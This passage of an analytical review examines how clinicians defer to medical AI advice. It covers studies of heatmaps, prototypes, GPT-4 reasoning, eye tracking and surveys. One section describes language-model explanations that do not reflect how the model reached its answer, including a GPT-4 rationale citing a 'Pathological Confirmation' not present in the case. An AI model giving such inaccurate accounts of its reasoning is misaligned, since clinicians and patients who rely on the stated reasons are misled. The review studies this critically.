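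This seems to show that boxes encourage people to accept errors, and RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) warns that physicians may rely too much on AI that points to a specific area. But the measure divides alignment by decision time, so it can't easily separate trust from reading time. If alignment is 100%, a 20-second decision scores 5% per second and a 25-second one scores 4%. Comparing an X-ray with a prototype takes longer than looking at a box, so prototypes would lower the score even if physicians checked both displays equally well and accepted the advice equally often. Physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with boxes and 23 seconds with prototypes.

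Quick agreement isn't always careless. The physicians had already looked at the X-ray, and some will have agreed quickly because they had reached the same diagnosis. Accuracy is a better guide to harm than speed of agreement, and it didn't clearly differ between the displays when the advice was wrong.

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful the physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnosis. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated correct advice 1.2 points more useful than wrong advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points more useful. This suggests that radiologists were better at recognising when the AI was wrong.

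### A systematically biased model

Planted errors like ChestAId's occur in random cases. A real model may instead repeat the same error, for example by calling a lesion melanoma whenever there is a surgical mark beside it. Visual explanations ought to be most useful against this kind of error, because a clinician who keeps seeing the mark highlighted might realise that the model is relying on it.

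Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested clinicians with a systematically biased model. The clinicians did somewhat better when the biased output came with explanations, but the improvement was not significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a safeguard against flawed AI.

The non-significant improvement seriously weakens the argument that a hospital can safely use a questionable model as long as it shows clinicians what the model relied on, though it doesn't prove that explanations are useless. To benefit from an explanation, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted region is irrelevant, conclude that the model is wrong rather than that she has overlooked something, and then find the right diagnosis herself. Some biases also don't show up on a heatmap. For example, a model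 that overestimates the chance of pneumonia in older patients might still highlight their lungs.

In an editorial published with the study, Rohan Khera of Yale and his colleagues add that time pressure is likely to make matters worse. They also note that deference can benefit patients when a model performs well for them. But clinicians usually don't know which patients those are, and they can't find out from a saliency map.

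### Reasons in a dermatologist's terms

Heatmaps show which part of an image influenced a diagnosis but not why, and one possible solution is to add the reasons. Chanda and colleagues built a system that distinguishes melanomas from moles and explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms. A dermatologist can see which recognised feature of melanoma the system reports and check whether the lesion has it.

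Chanda and colleagues tested the system in three phases and found that its explanations agreed closely with those of dermatologists. The explanations significantly increased the dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, compared with conventional AI support. The researchers also set out to measure accuracy, but their summary of the results reports no gain from adding the explanations.

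Higher confidence without higher accuracy can help or harm, depending on how confident clinicians were to begin with. Suppose a dermatologist is right about 75% of lesions and is 65% confident on average. If explanations raise her confidence to 75%, she will judge better when to ask for a second opinion, but if she starts at 75% and rises to 85%, she will be overconfident. It would also help to know whether her confidence rises mainly on the lesions she gets right, which a comparison of averages can't show.

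Close agreement with dermatologists' explanations doesn't prove that the system's reasons are good. A system could learn to name the features that dermatologists usually name for melanoma, and name the same features when it mistakes a mole for a melanoma. But a named feature is easier to refute than a heatmap because it is a specific claim. If the system reports an irregular pigment network at the edge of a lesion and the network there is regular, the dermatologist can see an error that a heatmap would have concealed.

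She does have to look, though. Chanda and colleagues mention an earlier large reader study in dermatology in which participants mostly ignored the explanations.

### Heatmaps beside altered advice on mammograms

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. Six breast radiologists, two each with low, moderate and high levels of experience, read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI advice, and finally with the advice and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The phases were at least a month apart.

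The AI placed each mammogram in a category similar to those of BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 2 means benign, 3 probably benign and 4 suspicious. For 30% of the mammograms, the researchers shifted the advice by one category without telling the radiologists, a change large enough to matter but small enough to be plausible. The radiologists saw the advice before giving their own opinion in half of these cases and after it in the other half. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the number of readings in which they followed the altered advice.

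| When the advice appeared | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's opinion | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After the radiologist's opinion | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The rate of harmful deference fell by about half with heatmaps, whether or not the advice came first. The least experienced radiologists improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% when the advice came first. The most experienced followed 30.0% of altered recommendations without heatmaps and still followed about one in six with them.

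Some of these readings may not be harmful deference. Radiologists often differ by one category on the same mammogram, so a radiologist might have chosen the altered category without any advice. An alteration could also, in principle, have corrected a mistake by the AI. But these problems would inflate the rates both with and without heatmaps, so they don't explain why the rate fell.

### Whether the heatmaps gave the errors away

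Visual explanations seemed to protect radiologists from wrong advice in Pesapane and colleagues' study but not in Prinster and colleagues'. The difference may come from how each team produced the explanations shown with the wrong advice.

Prinster's team had radiologists make an explanation for each piece of advice, including the wrong advice. If ChestAId wrongly reported pneumonia in the left lower lobe, the box supported that diagnosis, so a physician could find the error only by examining the lung.

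Pesapane's team took the output of a working network and changed the category shown on the screen. It is unclear from AuntMinnieEurope's account whether they also changed the heatmap, and the meaning of the result depends heavily on this.

Suppose the network rated a mammogram 4 because of a small mass, and the researchers changed the displayed rating to 3 but left the heatmap as it was. The radiologist would see the words "probably benign" next to a heatmap that still highlighted the mass that had led to the 4, and the mismatch might make her look again. This would reduce her deference to the AI for a reason that doesn't exist in practice, because when a real AI makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same mistaken calculation.

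The experiment could instead have used a new heatmap made for the altered category, if the network gave each category its own score. The result would then be much more relevant to real errors. But heatmaps for neighbouring categories can look nearly identical, as in the example with two features, so it would be less obvious how the heatmaps helped. They might have drawn attention to the right part of the breast, or just slowed the radiologists down.

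An experiment could distinguish these explanations by showing some altered advice with the original heatmap and some with a recalculated one. If deference fell only with the original heatmaps, the benefit would come from the mismatch between heatmap and advice. A better experiment would keep the network's own errors and compare readings with and without its heatmaps. Without such a test, the fall from 36.1% to 17.8% isn't good evidence that heatmaps expose an AI's real mistakes.

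The two studies also made different comparisons, so they may not conflict. Pesapane and colleagues compared a heatmap with no explanation, while Prinster and colleagues compared one explanation with another. If boxes and prototypes reduced deference to wrong advice by the same amount, Prinster's experiment would not detect the reduction. The readers differed as well. Breast radiologists reading mammograms are better able to use a heatmap than junior emergency medicine doctors reading chest X-rays.

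Even with heatmaps, the breast radiologists followed more than one in six of the altered recommendations. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the researchers suggest that the radiologists may have misread the heatmaps, given too much weight to the AI's apparent confidence, or relied on quick judgements under time pressure.

### The order of the phases and the six readers

In the mammography study, the radiologists always saw the heatmaps last, after they had read each mammogram twice and spent a whole phase with an AI that was wrong unusually often. Some of the fall in their deference to the AI could therefore be due to practice, memory or growing suspicion of it.

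Memory of particular outputs is probably the smallest of these concerns, since Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of it after gaps of two weeks or more, and Pesapane's radiologists waited at least a month. But a break doesn't make radiologists forget general lessons about the AI. A radiologist who noticed several bad recommendations in the second phase could have started the third determined to check everything, and that change would look like an effect of the heatmaps.

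If the radiologists had simply become more suspicious of the AI, they should also have rejected more of its correct advice. On the mammograms with unaltered advice, their accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, so they can't have stopped using the AI altogether. A better test of this would be to compare the 90.1% with their accuracy on the same mammograms in the second phase, when they had AI without heatmaps. A crossover design, with half of the radiologists given heatmaps in the second phase and the other half in the third, would have separated the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of the order.

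The size of the effect is also somewhat uncertain. The counts in the table imply that heatmaps multiplied the odds of deference by about 0.38 when the advice came first, but the study's adjusted estimate is 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). The adjusted estimate would reduce deference from 36.1% to about 24%, not 17.8%. It isn't clear what in the adjustment accounts for the gap, but a reduction of a third is a safer reading than a half.

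Those 180 readings also came from only six radiologists, two at each level of experience, so the larger benefit to junior readers could reflect one person's habits. Deference fell at every level, however, which makes it less likely that a single reader produced the whole result. Pesapane and colleagues present the study as a demonstration that deference exists and can be changed, not as an estimate of how often it happens in screening. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in a screening clinic, and the researchers acknowledge that a 30% error rate is much higher than a deployed system's would be.

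An earlier mammography study has similar weaknesses. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, four radiologists classified 200 cropped images of suspicious lesions as benign or malignant, and did so again six weeks later. They saw the AI's output only after the second reading. Even if that output caused the improvement reported in the title, the heatmap may not have, because the display also showed the probability of the predicted diagnosis.

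Pesapane and colleagues recommend that radiologists read each mammogram and record their impression before seeing the AI's advice, but their own results give this little support. Radiologists followed altered advice in 33.9% of readings when they had already formed an opinion and in 36.1% when the advice came first, a difference of four readings out of 180. Recording a first impression may still be useful for training, because radiologists can then review the cases in which they changed a right answer to a wrong one. The researchers also suggest this kind of teaching, particularly for radiologists early in their careers.

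## Experiments with written explanations from language models

A language model can explain a diagnosis in writing, for example by saying that a lesion is probably a melanoma because its border is irregular. Like the features Chanda's system named, written reasons give a clinician specific claims to check against the image. They could also make errors more convincing, as in the *Radiology* study, where readers accepted more wrong suggestions when the rationale was better.

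### A diagnosis, a list or an argument

Spitzer and colleagues compared three kinds of output from GPT-4. They asked 101 US radiologists, who had 13.6 years' experience on average, to diagnose 20 cases each from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. For each case, the radiologists read a short description, looked at one or two CT or MRI images, and typed in a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI and each of the others to see one of the three kinds of output.

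| What the radiologists saw | Radiologists | Average length | Accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | 63 words | 5.0 points higher (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with a comment on each | 30 | 209 words | 2.5 points higher (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 189 words | 12.2 points higher (5.3 to 19.2) |

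Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also more accurate than those who saw the single diagnosis, by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2), and those who saw the list, by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). But GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so even the group that saw the reasoning would have done better on these cases by copying its answers.

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether to follow or override GPT-4. To test this, they counted how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's, depending on whether its diagnosis and explanation were right. When GPT-4 gave a list of diagnoses, a match means agreeing with the first one.

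| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Single diagnosis | List | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the first item on its list in 80.0% of cases, the single diagnosis in 30.6%, and the diagnosis with reasoning in 30.4%. Showing the reasoning was therefore much safer than showing a list, but it helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors no more than showing the diagnosis alone.

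Showing GPT-4's reasoning had its clearest advantage over showing a single diagnosis when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong (94.0% against 81.2%). Radiologists accepted a correct diagnosis slightly more often when its explanation was faulty than when it was sound, which is hard to reconcile with careful checking. They may have recognised the diagnosis as right and ignored the explanation, or found a detailed explanation reassuring whatever it contained.

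These percentages come from very few cases. GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong in four cases with reasoning and five without it, and when it gave a list of diagnoses, the first was wrong in seven. The errors in the list may have been more tempting than the others. The radiologists also didn't record a diagnosis before seeing GPT-4's, so some of those who matched a wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake alone.

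### How secure the advantage of reasoning is

GPT-4 diagnosed one more case correctly when it gave its reasoning than when it gave a single diagnosis. If 90% of radiologists diagnosed a case correctly when the advice was right, and 40% when it was wrong, one more case with correct advice would raise their average accuracy by 2.5 points, about a third of the 7.2 points.

To remove this effect, Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally correct in every group. The published percentages imply that this left 8 of the 20 cases. On these, accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the single diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with reasoning, and reasoning no longer had a significant effect. This doesn't show that reasoning is useless, because accuracy was so high that GPT-4 must have been right about nearly all eight cases, leaving little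 room for improvement and almost no errors to catch. Spitzer and colleagues also point out that this method discards the cases where advice made the most difference.

Their other analysis, which keeps every case and adjusts for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, supports their conclusion. Radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with a single diagnosis (P = 0.016), and about 2.8 times as high as with the list (P < 0.001). At an odds ratio of 1.7, a radiologist who was right 65% of the time with a single diagnosis would be right about 75% of the time with reasoning.

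This adjustment may, however, overstate the benefit of step-by-step explanations. The published percentages imply that GPT-4's step-by-step explanation was wrong for half of the cases it diagnosed correctly. The analysis compensates for those wrong explanations, but a longer explanation has more room for errors, so the errors are part of the format's effect.

The advantage over a single diagnosis was also weaker in other checks. After adjusting for the radiologists' experience and skills, Spitzer and colleagues estimated it at 7.0 points, which was not significant (P = 0.081). After they adjusted for decision time and text length, it was only about 2.5 points, but this figure is hard to interpret because length depends so much on the format. The evidence that showing reasoning works better than showing a list of diagnoses is stronger.

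### Why a list might narrow the search

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of possible diagnoses can make radiologists consider fewer alternatives, because a radiologist who sees five named diseases may not think of a sixth. They cite research on fault trees, which are diagrams that branch into the possible causes of a problem. People tend to overlook causes that a diagram omits, and a diagram with more branches can seem more complete.

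A narrowed search could explain some errors in the experiment. In four cases, including that of the woman with eye melanoma, GPT-4's list left out the right diagnosis. In three others, the first item was wrong and the second was right. A narrowed search can't explain why a radiologist chose the first item in those three cases, since the right diagnosis was on the list too. She may have trusted the ranking too much. In its comments on the eye melanoma case, GPT-4 labelled the first item "Best Fit" and the last "Least Likely".

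The experiment provides no direct evidence that lists narrow the diagnoses radiologists consider, because every list had five items. Researchers could test this by varying the number of items, or by comparing how often radiologists with a list and radiologists without AI name a disease that isn't on it. Lists are not always harmful. Tschandl's raters gained 13 points when they saw percentages for seven diagnoses, but those seven were the only possible answers, so the right one was always shown.

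### Text and heatmaps for chest X-rays

Spitzer's experiment can't isolate the effect of the explanation because GPT-4's diagnoses changed with the format. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, avoided this problem by using the same image classifier for every display. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students, and aimed to recruit people who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right 70% of the time. The suggestion appeared alone on 20 X-rays, with an added Grad-CAM heatmap on 20, with an added written explanation on 20 and with both on 20. A model trained on real radiology reports wrote the explanations, so they sounded much like a radiologist's.

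Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% with the other displays.

Because the AI was right 70% of the time, a gain of about 3 points when it was right would have offset that loss. With a more accurate AI, the same behaviour would make written explanations slightly helpful overall.

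Three radiologists also rated how much of the information in each explanation was correct. An explanation could be relatively accurate even when the AI suggested the wrong finding, for example if it correctly described a cloudy area but attributed it to the wrong disease. In such cases, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI's wrong suggestion than with no explanation.

Text and a heatmap together worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the AI's answer, meaning a good explanation of a right finding or a poor explanation of a wrong one. In those cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. When the quality did not match, they were 3.9 points less accurate with both than with no explanation (p = 0.06). Clinicians don't know in advance whether the quality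 will match, so the overall result is the better guide to what a hospital should expect. Some differences between displays lost significance after correction for multiple tests, but the benefit of text and a heatmap together in matched cases remained significant.

Participants nevertheless preferred the text, ranking it first on average and the heatmap last. They thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. They spent 42.8 seconds per X-ray with text, compared with 36.0 with the suggestion alone.

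### Lay people and primary care physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared four displays in two larger groups. In one group, 623 members of the public each decided whether 12 skin lesions were moles or melanomas. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was always right about ten and wrong about two. Each participant saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with a heatmap, three similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

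Accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows how it changed with each display.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 8.6 points higher | 14.6 points lower | 4.8 points higher |
| With heatmap | 9.5 points higher | 15.3 points lower | 5.5 points higher |
| With similar images | 10.9 points higher | 17.0 points lower | 6.3 points higher |
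| With text | 13.4 points higher | 21.1 points lower | 7.7 points higher |

Lay people followed the AI most when its prediction came with a written explanation. The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly larger with the explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.035), although the differences between the two displays were not significant for right or wrong advice taken separately. On these figures, adding the explanation would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, but it would also make each of the AI's errors more harmful.

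The similar images partly fill a gap left by the retrieval trials. The software selected only images whose diagnosis matched the AI's prediction, so when the AI was wrong, all three images supported the wrong diagnosis. Lay people's accuracy fell slightly more with these images than with the prediction alone, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers did not vary how closely the images resembled the lesion.

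The other group was 153 primary care physicians, who had a much harder task. They typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 images, most of which showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time. The AI was right about 79% of the time, again because of how the researchers selected the images.

With AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct about 33% of the time. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone, 21.6 with a heatmap, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with text. Clinicians in this sample did best without an explanation, as Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, but the 8.1-point difference between text and the prediction alone was not significant (95% confidence interval −4.4 to 20.7).

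The physicians also gave the AI little weight. Their accuracy of 33% means that when the AI offered the correct diagnosis, they ranked it first at most about two-fifths of the time. They often listed it second or third, since their three diagnoses included the correct one about 60% of the time.

### Whether physicians resisted wrong advice

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any display. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors, even when written explanations accompany them. But the physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so they had almost none to lose, while lay people started at about 70% and could fall much further. A physician's score also would not change if she switched from one wrong diagnosis to a different wrong diagnosis suggested by the AI.

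Comparing the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task is fairer. The researchers classed participants as "deferential" if they got some cases right when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037), which suggests that clinical experience offers some protection against deference. However, this measure also does not separate deference from low accuracy. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 70% to 80% chance of missing all of the two or three cases that the AI got wrong.

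The physicians may also be less resilient if they see the AI's answer first. The study randomised whether participants made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. Final accuracy was about the same either way, but among physicians who saw text, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, presents this as physicians' weak point. But with four displays and two orders, each combination had only about 19 physicians, so 19 points is a difference of roughly four people.

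Written explanations had one apparent benefit for the physicians, whose confidence tracked their accuracy better with the explanations than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08). This could help them decide when to refer a patient. Among lay people, the explanations made confidence track accuracy less well when the AI was wrong.

Physicians in Xu's experiment benefited least from text explanations, while radiologists in Spitzer's benefited most from explanations that gave reasoning. In both cases, the evidence for a difference from showing the diagnosis alone is not very strong. Xu's and Kayser's experiments are better evidence about the effect of the explanation itself, because the diagnosis stayed the same across conditions. Neither team found that adding text made clinicians more accurate overall.

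### Whether the text describes how the model reached its answer

Kayser and colleagues distinguish three qualities of an explanation. It is correct if its claims are true, plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it describes how the model reached its answer. A radiologist can judge correctness and plausibility by reading the text and looking at the image, but she can't judge faithfulness this way.

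In Xu's experiment, a separate image classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave GPT-4V the image and the classifier's diagnosis, whether right or wrong, and prompted it to explain the reasons for that diagnosis. GPT-4V had no information about the classifier's calculations, so its explanation could have matched the classifier's actual reasons only by coincidence. It would have produced an argument for melanoma or for a mole depending on which label it received, so the existence of an argument was not evidence for either diagnosis.

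A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. If it states a diagnosis before giving its reasons, those reasons can't have produced the diagnosis. This happened in the example that Spitzer and colleagues published, although the format was supposed to show step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 began with the correct diagnosis, metastatic eye melanoma, and then listed findings in support. One was headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description contained no laboratory result, only a statement that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue.

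When a language model writes its reasons before its answer, the reasons can influence the answer and often improve it, but something else may still have determined the answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite studies in which a model's stated reasoning did not reflect how it reached its answer. They add that many products show users only a summary of the reasoning, sometimes written by a smaller model.

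A clinician can still learn something from checking an unfaithful explanation. Suppose an AI reports pneumonia because the X-ray came from a portable machine, which hospitals tend to use for sicker patients, but its written explanation cites a cloudy area at the base of the left lung. If the radiologist looks and finds no cloudy area, she has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. If she finds one, it supports pneumonia as much as if she had noticed it without help.

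As with a heatmap, though, she would be wrong to conclude that the AI had used the cloudy area or would read the next patient's X-ray sensibly. The text could also mislead her about how much the AI's evidence overlaps with her own, and so about how much weight to give its diagnosis.

An explanation can also be factually correct and still support the wrong diagnosis. In one of Xu's cases, the classifier mistook an atypical mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's text correctly described the lesion as asymmetrical. Atypical moles are often asymmetrical too. If, hypothetically, 80% of melanomas and 50% of atypical moles were asymmetrical, asymmetry would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 for melanoma over an atypical mole. GPT-4V was also asked only for reasons in favour of the diagnosis, so a reader would not learn of any evidence against it.

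Lack and colleagues argue that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking models to explain their answers. They worry that text resembling human reasoning makes a model seem like an authority worth deferring to. The concern is reasonable given how lay people responded in Xu's experiment, but their paper doesn't test it, and a ban would also remove explanations that lead a clinician to look at something she had missed. She can use the text as a list of features to check, as long as she also asks whether each feature distinguishes the suggested diagnosis from the main alternative. For the atypical mole, she would need to know whether the lesion was more asymmetrical than such moles usually are.

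## Eye tracking, interviews and records of use

When a reader misses a cancer after seeing the AI's output, her answer alone doesn't show whether she overlooked the cancer or saw it and dismissed it. Researchers can track her eye movements to investigate which happened. They can use interviews and surveys to learn what clinicians want from a display and what reasons they give for ignoring it, and clinic records to see what clinicians do with real patients.

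### Where readers look when the AI misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marks those that score at least 10. These mammograms are the error-heavy test set mentioned earlier, in which the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 cancer-free mammograms.

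| Cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 cancers the AI missed | Fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 14 cancer-free cases the AI marked | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |
| 14 cancer-free cases the AI marked | Length of each fixation | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

A fixation is a pause of the gaze on one spot. All four differences were statistically significant. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* links the shorter fixations to the missed cancers. The researchers' abstract links them to something else and is more likely to be right. According to Hall, readers' fixations did not change when the AI was correct.

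The median reader found 10 of the 14 missed cancers without AI, but only 5 or 6 with it. With AI, readers made only about one fewer fixation in a 30-second reading. This seems too small a change to explain four or five extra misses, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless. Comparing how long they looked at the cancers would be a better test.

Readers also correctly cleared more of the cancer-free mammograms that the AI had marked, although a mark should have made them more suspicious. They may have been less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain this result and part of the fall in sensitivity. Low scores may also have reassured them. In one example reproduced by AuntMinnie, a normal mammogram had two marks scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. A group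 that read the cases twice without AI would have shown how much of the change came from repetition.

### The absence of a mark as advice

If an AI usually marks cancers, an unmarked mammogram is evidence that the woman doesn't have cancer, so it is reasonable for a radiologist to give the absence of a mark some weight. Suppose an AI marks 85% of cancers and 10% of cancer-free mammograms. The absence of a mark then has a likelihood ratio of 15/90, or one-sixth. A radiologist who gives a faint density a 20% chance of being cancer should lower her estimate to about 4% if her judgement and the AI's are independent, and should probably lower it less if they overlap.

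In Taib and colleagues' test set, however, the absence of AI marks on a mammogram was almost no evidence of whether cancer was present. The AI missed 35% of the cancers and left 30% of the cancer-free mammograms unmarked. If the mammograms with missed cancers had no marks elsewhere, the absence of a mark had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, very slightly in favour of cancer. Readers who relied on unmarked mammograms as they might with a good AI in a clinic would have done badly. The study suggests that a missing mark can mislead even experienced readers.

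Leaving a region unmarked can also withhold useful information, because a region that scores 9 looks the same as one that scores 0. Lowering the cut-off would leave fewer cancers unmarked but add marks elsewhere. The median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, although cases with many marks may also be harder to read. AuntMinnie reports that the researchers want vendors to reduce missed cancers without adding marks. Vendors would need a more accurate model to do this, because changing the cut-off can't achieve both.

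A more selective search can also help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The study had 12 radiologists and 150 cases, half of them with cancer, according to Technology Networks' *AI support improves accuracy in breast cancer screening*. The results are compatible with those of Taib and colleagues, because focusing on the areas an AI marks improves detection when the marks are right and makes it worse when they miss the cancer.

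Readers may also differ greatly in how they respond when AI leaves an abnormality unmarked. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) reports a pilot study in which three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes around abnormalities. The published figures imply that 12 abnormal X-rays had no box in the AI condition. On these, one radiologist gave 8 correct answers without AI and 2 with it, while the others improved from 7 to 8 and from 5 to 7. When the boxes were correct, all three became more accurate and their gaze travelled further across the image, so boxes don't always narrow the search. The researchers simulated the AI, and three readers are too few to show which response is typical.

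### Residents who became more confident

An AI can also change how sure readers are without changing their answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging read 112 examinations, gave each breast a BI-RADS category and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they read the examinations again with an AI that marked suspicious regions and reported either no findings or a low, medium or high level of suspicion.

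The residents changed their category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 increased from 70.0% to 81.3%, while exact agreement with two expert radiologists barely changed, from 46.6% to 47.6%. The residents did improve on one important measure, placing 82.3% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious (category 4 or 5) in those categories with AI, compared with 72.0% before.

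No control group reread the examinations without AI, so the AI may not have caused the extra confidence. The residents also saw their own first answers, and reaching the same conclusion twice could have made them more confident anyway.

The direction of the category changes is better evidence that the AI influenced them. When the AI reported no findings, residents lowered their category in 67 readings and raised it in 12. When it reported high suspicion, they raised it in 63 and lowered it in 3. A second look alone could have produced some of this pattern, because the AI might flag the same obvious abnormality that a resident missed at first and noticed on the second look.

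The downgrades may not have been justified, because the AI analysed only ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, while the residents also had tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin slices. If a resident had noticed something on the slices, the AI's negative result was little reason to dismiss it.

Residents chose one of three reasons for each change. When they changed only their confidence and kept their original category, they said in 83.4% of cases that they trusted the AI over their initial judgement. The list had no option for becoming more confident when the AI agreed, so many residents may have picked the closest reason without having deferred to the AI. When they changed the category, 36.6% of the reasons were that the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, and 32.4% were trust in the AI.

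### What radiologists want on the screen

In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, researchers in Thailand interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts about chest X-ray tools. Both groups considered heatmaps and confidence levels essential. The radiologists tended to want practical information, and some also wanted to know why the AI had flagged a region, how it calculated its confidence, and which findings it detected well or poorly. The AI experts put more emphasis on explaining the training data.

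Many radiologists preferred to form their own impression first. They would then return to the X-ray to check any disagreement with the AI. Urgent findings, such as a collapsed lung, could have priority. One participant suggested hiding ambiguous findings or labelling them as uncertain when the diagnosis depends on the patient's history, as it often does with tuberculosis.

Most complaints about clutter concerned the amount of information and its arrangement. One radiologist found it annoying when software produced a separate heatmap for every tiny finding. Another wanted labels showing which finding each highlighted region belonged to. Some radiologists disliked long text, and one AI expert thought numbers were acceptable in moderation. These radiologists read about 31 chest X-rays a day, so small inconveniences add up.

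The researchers propose showing the location and confidence first, with technical details available on request. This is a sensible compromise, but they haven't tested whether it improves decisions. They also didn't show participants a common display, so people who asked for "less information" may have had different products in mind.

A percentage can be easy to read, but the researchers cite a usability test in which radiologists did not know how to interpret confidence values. Reporting took 14 seconds longer with AI, largely because of time spent on heatmaps, although the difference was not statistically significant. Tang's comparison of displays also showed that preferences do not reliably predict performance.

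### Stated reasons and measured behaviour

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used an AI that highlights possible bleeding on brain scans. Half said they trusted it when it agreed with them, but only two (3.1%) said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Their main complaint was false alarms, often caused by calcium deposits or image artefacts. Some also said the output arrived too late to be useful. Only four (6.2%) said they examined a scan less thoroughly after a negative result.

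Radiologists elsewhere have followed AI more often than these answers suggest. In Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, an alert appeared only if a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious and the AI had classified it as highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts (48%).

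The tools and the decisions were different, so this comparison doesn't prove that the surveyed radiologists misjudged themselves. The mammography AI issued alerts for only about the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations, and accepting an alert led to a discussion with colleagues before anyone recalled the woman. The brain-scan AI may have deserved less weight because of its false alarms.

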